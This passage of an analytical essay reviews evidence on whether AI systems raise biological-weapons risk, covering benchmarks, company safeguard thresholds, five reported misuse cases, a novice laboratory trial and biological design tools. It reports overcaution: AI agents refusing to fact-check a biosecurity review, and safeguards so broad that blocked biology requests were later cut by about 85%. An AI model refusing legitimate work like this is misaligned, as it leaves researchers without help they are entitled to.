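Ho and Berg had three main complaints about the tests. Models had rapidly matched or passed expert scores on most public benchmarks, but it was unclear what those scores implied about a real attempt to make a biological weapon. Companies gave so little detail about their private tests that readers mostly had to trust them. And the tests hardly measured the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important, such as the need for hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory.

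They considered the VCT a partial exception to the first complaint, since it was difficult and focused on practical knowledge. They also corrected Anthropic for calling it "saturated", which normally means that models score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to be useful in distinguishing between them. The top score on the VCT was 43.8%, so models still had plenty of room to improve. Anthropic seemed to have confused outscoring the experts with approaching the maximum score.

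Ho and Berg were more inclined to trust outside evaluators, such as government institutes, RAND and SecureBio, because a company might test too little so that it wouldn't have to add safeguards. But outsiders often lacked access to new models before release. Companies also rarely ran one another's private tests, so nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's written trial.

Their defence of Anthropic depends on the mostly unstated premise that the burden of the precaution was small compared with the harm it might prevent. This was probably true in May 2025, when Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderately to computing costs and to block a narrow range of material. The premise needs checking again each time a company widens its safeguards.

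In August 2026, more than a year after Ho and Berg's analysis, Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, published *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026). The paper reviewed the field's benchmarks, human trials and company frameworks. It concentrated on the gap between their measurements and an estimate of real-world risk, and on the research still needed to connect the two.

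The safeguards also interfered with Turner's own work. He asked a group of AI agents to check the statistics and citations in his review, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because the review discussed dual-use technology and red-teaming. He gave up and checked it himself.

### The argument moves from novices to experts

By 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped debating whether its best models could help novices. It now distinguished two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall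 assessment of risk. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1.

The uncertainty about novices recurred at the second threshold, CB-2. Anthropic called CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model still used the VCT, but only to test for the lower threshold.

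Anthropic gave a clearer answer in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same result for that model. Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

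Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a decision about safeguards, not a finding that novices could make a weapon with the model. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who lacked the necessary ability, though it was uncertain about this too. The randomised trials with novices are better evidence on that point than any of these classifications.

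In November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Another reason for caution about these verdicts is that Anthropic had updated its threshold for novel weapons, as its August *Risk Report* (2026) shows. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition, but if it does so while its models are getting close to the threshold, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the models stayed below it because of their limited abilities or because the definition changed.

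Anthropic now releases its strongest models through a system much like the two-tier access AI Frontiers had recommended. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos.

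The wider safeguards blocked a good deal of legitimate science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the original safeguards were much broader than necessary, and it shows that a company can loosen a precaution once it sees how much legitimate work is being blocked.

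### Five cases of concerning research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Earlier evidence had not included an account of how people were actually using Anthropic's models, and Anthropic knew of no company that had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

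| Case | Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proposal to enhance a virus, with the work planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the proposal |
| 2 | Early plans for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, according to the company |
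| 3 | A grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Allowed it |
| 4 | A collection of venom molecules and a tool for optimising them, with a stated medical purpose | Helped to build both | Mostly allowed it |
| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

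These are records of real use, so they are closer to actual harm than any benchmark, but they do not document an attack or even an attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic said that the people involved were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. All five projects could have had legitimate purposes, including the third, which aimed to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes.

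The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because they were using Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it and would have had to hide their location even to work on a harmless vaccine. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The connection to a military institute in the first case is more troubling, as is the fifth researcher's request that Claude keep descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. But military institutes also do defensive research, and scientists may be vague for other reasons, such as confidentiality.

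Anthropic argued that an innocent appearance should not be very reassuring, because sophisticated actors hide their aims. It cited the Soviet Biopreparat programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good example, and it means that even an honest scientist might be contributing to a weapon. But the argument is hard to refute, since it can make both open and hidden intent look suspicious. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing who the scientists were.

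Some reporting went further than Anthropic had. The headline of the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggested attempts to make weapons, but the article explained that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, an Axios news article by Bettelheim and Owens (2026), called the cases "potential instances" of support for weapons development and quoted Anthropic's caution. The company had written that it did not take the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude".

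The cases provide even less evidence about uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. In the second case, which involved thousands of messages over several weeks, Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help with data analysis, study ideas and design. In the third, Claude saved somebody the work of writing a detailed application, which doesn't show that it helped with any experiment. At least some of the researchers could also turn to other companies' models when Claude refused, so any one company's model makes less difference.

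The scientists in these cases already had training, and some probably had laboratories and samples. This limits what the cases can show about the threat from novices, which dominated fears in 2023, but makes them more relevant to the threat from skilled actors, which most of Transformer's experts found more worrying. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its newest models.

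The safeguards mostly allowed the fourth and fifth projects because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were trained researchers working on new molecules. Anthropic concluded that it could not judge intent from technical requests alone, and that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. The cases reasonably support this conclusion, although Anthropic was already selling such a programme. Checking credentials would not have been enough, because these users appear to have been real scientists. Anthropic would also have had to decide which institutions and governments to trust, though by its own account it could tell little about their aims.

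## Do AI systems help novices do real laboratory work?

Anthropic's five cases had no control group, and written trials have one but don't include laboratory work. Hong and colleagues ran a trial in the summer of 2025 that had both. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Four of the 77 who could use LLMs completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet.

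Earlier hands-on studies, including work by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, were short or involved ten people or fewer. This study is still the best evidence on the fear about novices that dominated 2023.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Most participants were undergraduates, and about half were studying a subject related to biology. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours.

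The LLM group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The other group had search engines, YouTube, textbooks and read-only access to discussion forums. Software blocked that group's access to LLMs and to AI summaries in search results. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using LLMs before random assignment.

The five tasks were a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their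 samples did not know who had used an LLM.

The work was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, simplified the cloning, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry a project through from beginning to end. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask a person for help or study between sessions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. They registered the main outcome before the trial began, which made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

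### No effect, or a doubling?

The success rate was 5.2% in the LLM group and 6.6% in the internet group, a risk ratio of 0.79, so people with LLMs were about a fifth less likely to finish. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter, making no difference, or doubling it.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. One more success in the LLM group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. If LLMs doubled a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the LLM group in a trial of this size would still have fewer successes than the internet group about 8% of the time, which is too often for the researchers to rule out a doubling.

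The result is much harder to reconcile with a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. That would have been about 31 people in the LLM group, but only four completed them. They later estimated that the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, and half that chance of detecting a doubling.

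The internet group's result also shows how well novices did without AI. Experts had disagreed about how well they would do, according to Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, who wrote about its lessons for METR. Five people with hardly any laboratory experience completed all three core tasks using search engines and videos. The tasks were hard for novices, but a few could do them without an LLM, at least when given a laboratory.

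### Signs of a smaller benefit

The success rates for individual tasks look better for LLMs. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports them in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026).

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
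| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Only the cell culture difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and significant (p = 0.025). The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that LLM access "did improve" cell culture. This is a little too strong, because the comparison that included all participants was not statistically significant even with a one-sided test. They also did not correct for testing several tasks. But the speed, the number of attempts and the success rate all point the same way, so LLMs probably did help with this task.

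The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who gets far into a task is counted at every step along the way, so a few stronger people in the LLM group could have raised many of the rates at once. On the partial milestones that the researchers had chosen in advance, the LLM group did better on every task except virus production.

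Partial progress may still matter, because someone who has got most of the way might finish with a few more months. The trial can't show how many people would have finished, or whether the internet group would have caught up.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It let the results for each task inform the estimates for the others, and allowed for some participants being more skilled. The model estimated that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The model put the chance of any benefit at about 86%. (The upper limit happens to match that of the main comparison, but it comes from a different calculation.)

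This analysis was post hoc, meaning the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Such analyses deserve less weight because people who have seen the data can unintentionally choose a method that gives a more interesting answer. Hong and colleagues did a good deal to limit this risk by labelling the analysis as post hoc, publishing their code and comparing four versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates. They chose between the versions by how well each predicted results left out of the calculation, not by the size of the estimated effect.

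The 1.4-fold figure is therefore a reasonable best guess at the size of the effect, but it does not establish that there was one. It also depends heavily on the easier tasks, where more people succeeded, whereas the harder tasks are the ones that would stop most novices from producing a virus.

Active Site did not clearly separate the two analyses in its summary. Right after the 5% and 7% completion rates, it put the likely effect for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the post-hoc model's estimate for the core tasks. The planned comparison has a wider interval, especially at the lower end.

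### A much larger gain on a computer

In the same month, researchers at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which found that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them. This figure is an odds ratio, so it exaggerates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of scores. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. That is still a large gain, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

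The study had two groups of novices. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computer task each, with or without LLMs. Because each person in the first group worked both ways, differences in ability can't explain that group's gain, but ten people are weak evidence about novices in general.

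On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them. The experts scored 22.2%, with only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLMs. The novices had access to models that were already better than the experts at this test, so their higher score does not mean that they had become better virologists.

Many novices using LLMs would have done better to let the model answer alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with LLMs scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2% by itself. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and answers often seemed to contain model-written text. A participant could therefore improve their score considerably without learning much biology.

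The only task without a gain was a long virology design task, on which people scored 53.4% with LLMs and 58.2% without. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the LLMs' advantage. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks came from LLMs helping people find the right information. But the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this task is weak evidence for any explanation.

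The study's claim about safeguards needs similar care. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. In the results section, that figure is the share of participants whose written comments gave no indication of difficulty, and people often don't mention a problem unless asked.

### Why did the gain not carry over?

The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards can't explain the difference either, because the laboratory group used models without safety classifiers and still gained less. Chance alone is also a poor explanation. If LLMs had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 17 people in the LLM group would have completed the core tasks.

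Part of the explanation is that a correct answer is enough on a written test, but in a laboratory somebody has to carry it out, notice what went wrong and try again over several days. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. That makes sense if watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading a description of it.

The results for individual tasks don't fit very well with the sceptics' long-standing argument that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Cell culture depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and LLMs seem to have helped most there. They helped least with cloning, which starts with choosing the right pieces of DNA, a problem that people can solve at a desk.

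In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, compared participants' LLM conversations with their laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. Many of the 56, however, had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56, so the success rate for the manual work was about twice as high as it had first appeared.

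Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to wrong advice from the models. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. In the LLM group, 31 people chose the wrong pieces or the wrong method. If better advice had let them succeed at the same 41% rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 people in the group would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

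The reanalysis figures cover only the LLM group, so they show why its members failed but not why they did no better than the internet group. Hong and colleagues provide a partial comparison. People with LLMs submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

Novices were poorly equipped to catch such mistakes. A trained biologist might see that a recommendation makes no sense and ask again, while a beginner may spend a week following it. This could also explain why the LLM group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

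Some participants also used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. The evidence is mixed on whether better habits would have raised the success rate. People who used LLMs more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, nor were people who uploaded more images. These comparisons are hard to interpret because people whose experiments keep failing have more reason to ask for help.

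Eight weeks may also have been too short for small advantages to turn into finished work. But more time would have helped both groups, so it might have narrowed the gap as easily as widened it.

How far the null result applies to newer models depends on which explanation is right. A better LLM may not help much if the obstacle was manual skill, but if it was wrong advice, the problem should shrink as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The newer models also coped better with badly written questions. These improvements make a larger effect in the next trial more likely, but nobody has yet shown that novices succeed more often with the newer models.

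### The trials lag behind the models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, five weeks before the laboratory trial began. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after the model's release and six months after the last laboratory session. Participants could use OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the final two weeks. The computer-based study had a similar delay between model release and results, and only 11% of its participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through.

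No newer controlled laboratory trial with human participants appears to have been published by early December 2026, when these models were about a year and a half old. More recent evidence mostly concerns what models can do by themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI designed it to include the failed experiments and ambiguous images that tidier benchmarks leave out. These are closer to the problems a novice faces, but the benchmark does not involve novices.

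The same is true of the tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 that Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one test, an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model could complete alone. A good result would suggest that the model can plan and adapt. It would not show that a person could follow the plan with real equipment, although this limitation matters less if laboratories become more automated.

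The other large gap in the evidence concerns trained biologists. They can spot bad advice and already have manual skills, so a null result for novices does not tell us how much LLMs would help them. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 study did only written work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory. This suggests that beginners are not the only people whom AI helps less with laboratory work than with desk work. But the study was not a controlled trial, and even a modest benefit could matter to a skilled person stuck on one difficult step.

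Righetti thinks trials with experts will be considerably harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could cause harm needs closer supervision. In the article for METR, Righetti recommends starting pilot studies now and repeating large trials about every six months to check what the benchmarks seem to show.

Running a trial every six months would shorten the delay but not remove it. If each result still arrived nine months after the tested models were released, the latest result would always concern models nine to fifteen months old. Faster analysis would therefore help as much as more frequent trials. The first trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and Righetti expects later ones to go faster because the team has learned how to run them. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use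 an extra model is cheap, but measuring that model's effect separately would require another group of participants.

Righetti's proposal also assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial shows after release that the model is dangerous. A company can usually do this when people use the model through its servers, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a trial that finishes nine months later comes too late to inform the decision to release them.

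## Was the evidence different for specialised biological design tools?

The laboratory trial, like nearly every earlier controlled study, tested chatbots. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data instead of text, have a separate and shorter research record. No published trial appears to have measured how much they would help somebody cause harm, but one research team has used them to design working viruses.

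Jonas Sandbrink's 2023 essay *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* introduced the term "biological design tool" and explained why these tools should be judged separately from LLMs. LLMs mainly spread existing knowledge, so they could increase the number of people able to do harm. Design tools could let skilled people make something more harmful than they could before. Biosecurity researchers call these effects raising the floor and raising the ceiling. Sandbrink also suggested that design tools might make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to governments.

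Beginners find the tools hard to use. A reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, and could understand little of the results. Sandbrink thought design tools might eventually help less skilled people too, if the designs worked the first time without laboratory testing. In 2023 the tools could design only proteins with fairly simple functions, and Sandbrink called many of the risks speculative.

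### From predicted molecules to working viruses

Sandbrink's opening example came from chemistry. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, used a drug-discovery model to look for poisons instead of medicines. In six hours it generated 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic. Nobody made any of them, so nobody knows how many would have been as toxic as predicted or practical to make. The people running the model were also specialists in drug discovery.

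The exercise is good evidence that a tool built for medicine can be used for harmful purposes. But it provides little evidence about biological weapons, and it did not compare the model's proposals with what chemists could have come up with unaided.

Three years later, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built and tested bacteriophages that its models had designed. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team released a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025. Science published the final version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. The new viruses in the news that summer were therefore the same ones described in the preprint.

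The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA sequences much as an LLM learns from text. The researchers used a well-studied natural phage with 11 genes as a template, and generated and evaluated thousands of complete genomes. They built nearly 300 and tested them on harmless bacteria. Sixteen, or about one in 18, produced working viruses. This success rate is far from what Sandbrink imagined, which was designs that would work without laboratory testing.

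All sixteen came from the 61 designs with the fewest mutations that changed a protein.

| Protein-changing mutations | Designs tested | Working viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 5 | 3 |
| 25 to 50 | 42 | 11 |
| 50 to 75 | 14 | 2 |
| More than 75 | More than 200 | 0 |

Far fewer genomes would have survived if their mutations had been random. King and colleagues estimated about 2.3% in the first row and almost none in the other rows. The models had evidently learned something about what makes a virus work, but only within a limited distance of known viruses.

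Random mutation is also a weak baseline. Measuring uplift would require comparing the models' designs with those of skilled virologists working without them. King and colleagues note that researchers had previously struggled to engineer certain phage traits by hand, but they did not test the two approaches side by side. They did compare their phages with natural ones. A mixture containing the designed phages overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the original phage, while a mixture of its natural relatives did not. This result is promising for medicine and is the best evidence so far that AI-designed viruses can do something their natural relatives can't.

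The work took a lot of expertise, and a novice with the same models would have had little idea how to start. The researchers trained the models further on related phages, wrote their own software for finding genes because six standard programs had each missed some, and developed a way to test hundreds of designs.

As a safeguard, the Evo models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, a Scientific American news article, that Inglesby and his Johns Hopkins colleague Moritz Hanke called this commendable but warned that further training could partly undo it. They said nobody yet knew how easy that would be. Kovac also wrote that the phages could kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but the bacteria in the study were resistant to the original phage, not to antibiotics.

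A phage is very different from a virus that makes people ill. The National Academies, which President Biden's executive order had asked to study AI and biosecurity, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) a few months before the preprint. It found that AI models were still limited in predicting how pathogens cause disease. Steph Guerra of RAND took a similar view after the Science paper, saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Two weeks later, Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) argued for building defences before those thresholds are crossed.

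### Were the riskier tools harder to get?

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined whether developers restrict design tools that look dangerous in their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. They found more than 1,100 AI tools for biology, from 76 countries, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated red, for high concern, and another 15 amber. Zakaria's 2026 RAND presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that most of the 57 were less than 18 months old at the time of the research.

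The index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how openly available it was.

This is also a null result, and 57 tools is a small sample. With that many, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.36 or stronger, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Developers may therefore have been slightly more careful with riskier tools without this showing in the index. If so, their care did not prevent most of the riskiest tools from being openly released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 61.5% of the top-rated tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

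That percentage is less informative than the missing correlation, because the ratings reflected availability as well as capability. A tool could be rated red partly because anybody could download it. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues also point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed. Publishing a list of the most dangerous ones would be unwise, but without it outsiders can't check the ratings.

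Other evidence suggests restrictions are rare. The International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead attributes this openness partly to the norms of biomedical science, where researchers expect one another to share their work. Leading tools are also fairly cheap to develop, so many groups in different countries make them. Guerra told Axios that drug companies already restrict access to many of their tools and much of their data, and that she was more concerned about what universities and research institutes release openly.

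### A lower threshold, and little else

Executive Order 14110 paid separate attention to these tools. Its reporting requirement applied to general AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The government imposed this requirement two years before anyone reported a working AI-designed virus.

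The order's rule for biological tools affected hardly anyone, since Halstead could identify at most three publicly known models above its computing threshold. He also questioned whether computing power was a good guide to risk. For chatbots, more computing reliably brings more ability, but biological tools do such different jobs that a small one could be more dangerous than a large one. A still lower threshold would have caught more tools, though many would have been harmless. Manlangit and colleagues found that no equivalent rule for biological tools had replaced the order after its repeal.

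Most other attention went to chatbots, although Matheny's early warning had been mainly about AI designing new pathogens. The companies' frameworks covered their own general-purpose models, and RAND, OpenAI and Hong and colleagues all measured uplift from LLMs. Even at a House committee hearing specifically on AI and biology, speakers referred throughout to the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of LLMs, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. Halstead adds that the European Union's AI Act does not cover biological tools.

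Rules designed for chatbots do not transfer well to biological design tools. As Zakaria notes, the rules rely on content filters and on training models to refuse harmful requests. Users usually give a design tool a sequence or a structure rather than a request in ordinary language, so there may be no stated purpose on which to base a refusal. NTI also criticises early risk assessments for overlooking what is distinctive about design tools.

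### Did attention go to the better-evidenced risk?

Critics of the focus on chatbots can point out that an AI model has designed viruses that scientists then built, whereas novices with LLMs did no better than novices without them at the core laboratory tasks. Design tools are also more relevant to skilled attackers. Halstead estimates that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI. A chatbot that explains the basics adds little to what these people can do, but a good design tool might add a great deal.

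However, the phage study shows what specialists achieved with AI and a harmless virus. It doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker would do with a design tool than without one. The evidence on LLMs has faults, but it does include comparisons between people with and without them. LLMs also have far more users, and the few companies that make the most advanced ones can act on a worrying result, while nobody is in a position to restrict hundreds of free design tools from dozens of countries. Peppin and colleagues reviewed both kinds of system in December 2024 and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk, so they gave no reason to move attention from one to the other.

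The lack of direct evidence about design tools is also less reassuring than it would be for chatbots. Researchers can use a harmless task to test whether a chatbot teaches people something that experts already know. But Halstead observes that testing whether a design tool can produce a worse pathogen might require making and studying that pathogen, which would itself be dangerous. Nobody should run this experiment, even though it is the most important one, so the evidence will look thin whether or not the danger is real.

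Researchers could still track the risk by measuring how the success rate changes as designs move further from nature or genomes get larger. Phages are a reasonable stand-in for some purposes. If future models brought the results in the last row of the table close to those in the first, people should worry more about design tools, even though every virus in the experiment was harmless.

In 2023, neither risk had clearly better evidence. Concern about design tools rested on arguments like Sandbrink's and a list of molecules that nobody had made, while concern about LLMs rested on red-teaming without control groups. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a comment in the journal Nature, called on governments to clarify which of the risks deserved most attention. Since late 2025, the evidence that design tools can do something new has been stronger than the evidence that LLMs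 help novices in a laboratory. Policymakers therefore probably focused on chatbots more because they were familiar and made by a small number of companies than because of any finding that they were the greater danger. The newer evidence supports monitoring design tools more closely, but it does not show that anyone can use them to make a weapon.

### When an AI agent operates the tool

The distinction between the risks from LLMs and those from biological design tools has been weakening, as Sandbrink predicted. He warned that LLMs could let people operate design tools in ordinary language, giving more people access to more dangerous capabilities.

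An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose ten people could carry out an attack, each doing one unit of harm. LLMs raise their number to 20, and design tools triple the potential harm from anyone who can use them. If only the original ten can use the tools, the total potential harm rises from 10 units to 40. If an LLM lets the ten newcomers use them too, it rises to 60.

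AI agents, which are LLMs that can run software and carry out several steps on their own, are beginning to provide that access. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on choosing suitable tools and working with them. The agents could manage the first interactions, which might lower the expertise a user needs. Lee and colleagues recommended further tests of whether agents can produce good designs, which is harder and more worrying.

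*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with biologists on computer-based tasks related to work with viral DNA. The biologists had doctorates and at least two years' programming experience. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the best models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity, and the models could not yet automate the whole process. NTI reported in spring 2026 that coding agents had already made computational biology available to a much wider group of researchers.

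These findings weaken the earlier reassurance that novices could not use design tools. Laboratory work is still necessary, though. King and colleagues needed it for each of their viruses, and most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed to complete it. For now, agents probably matter most to people with laboratory skills who can't program, a group that dividing people into novices and experts tends to leave out.

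Agents could also help experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent coordinating several tools might both lower the barriers to entry and increase the maximum possible harm. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black add in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify biological models or build new ones, so restricting existing models may achieve less than it once would have.

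Testing an LLM and a design tool separately could miss what they can do together. The executive order's thresholds would have had the same weakness, because they applied to each model individually, and a small design tool operated by a general-purpose agent could have fallen below both thresholds. Company safeguards may do better, because a company can monitor what its own agent does with a design tool, which gives it some control over tools it did not make. It has no such control over somebody who runs an agent with published weights on their own computer, and most of the leading design tools are already free to download.

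## Could forecasts justify acting before direct evidence?

Nobody has measured how much an AI agent working with a biological design tool would help an attacker, and trial results come out too late to cover the newest systems. A government that wants to act in time therefore has to rely on forecasts.

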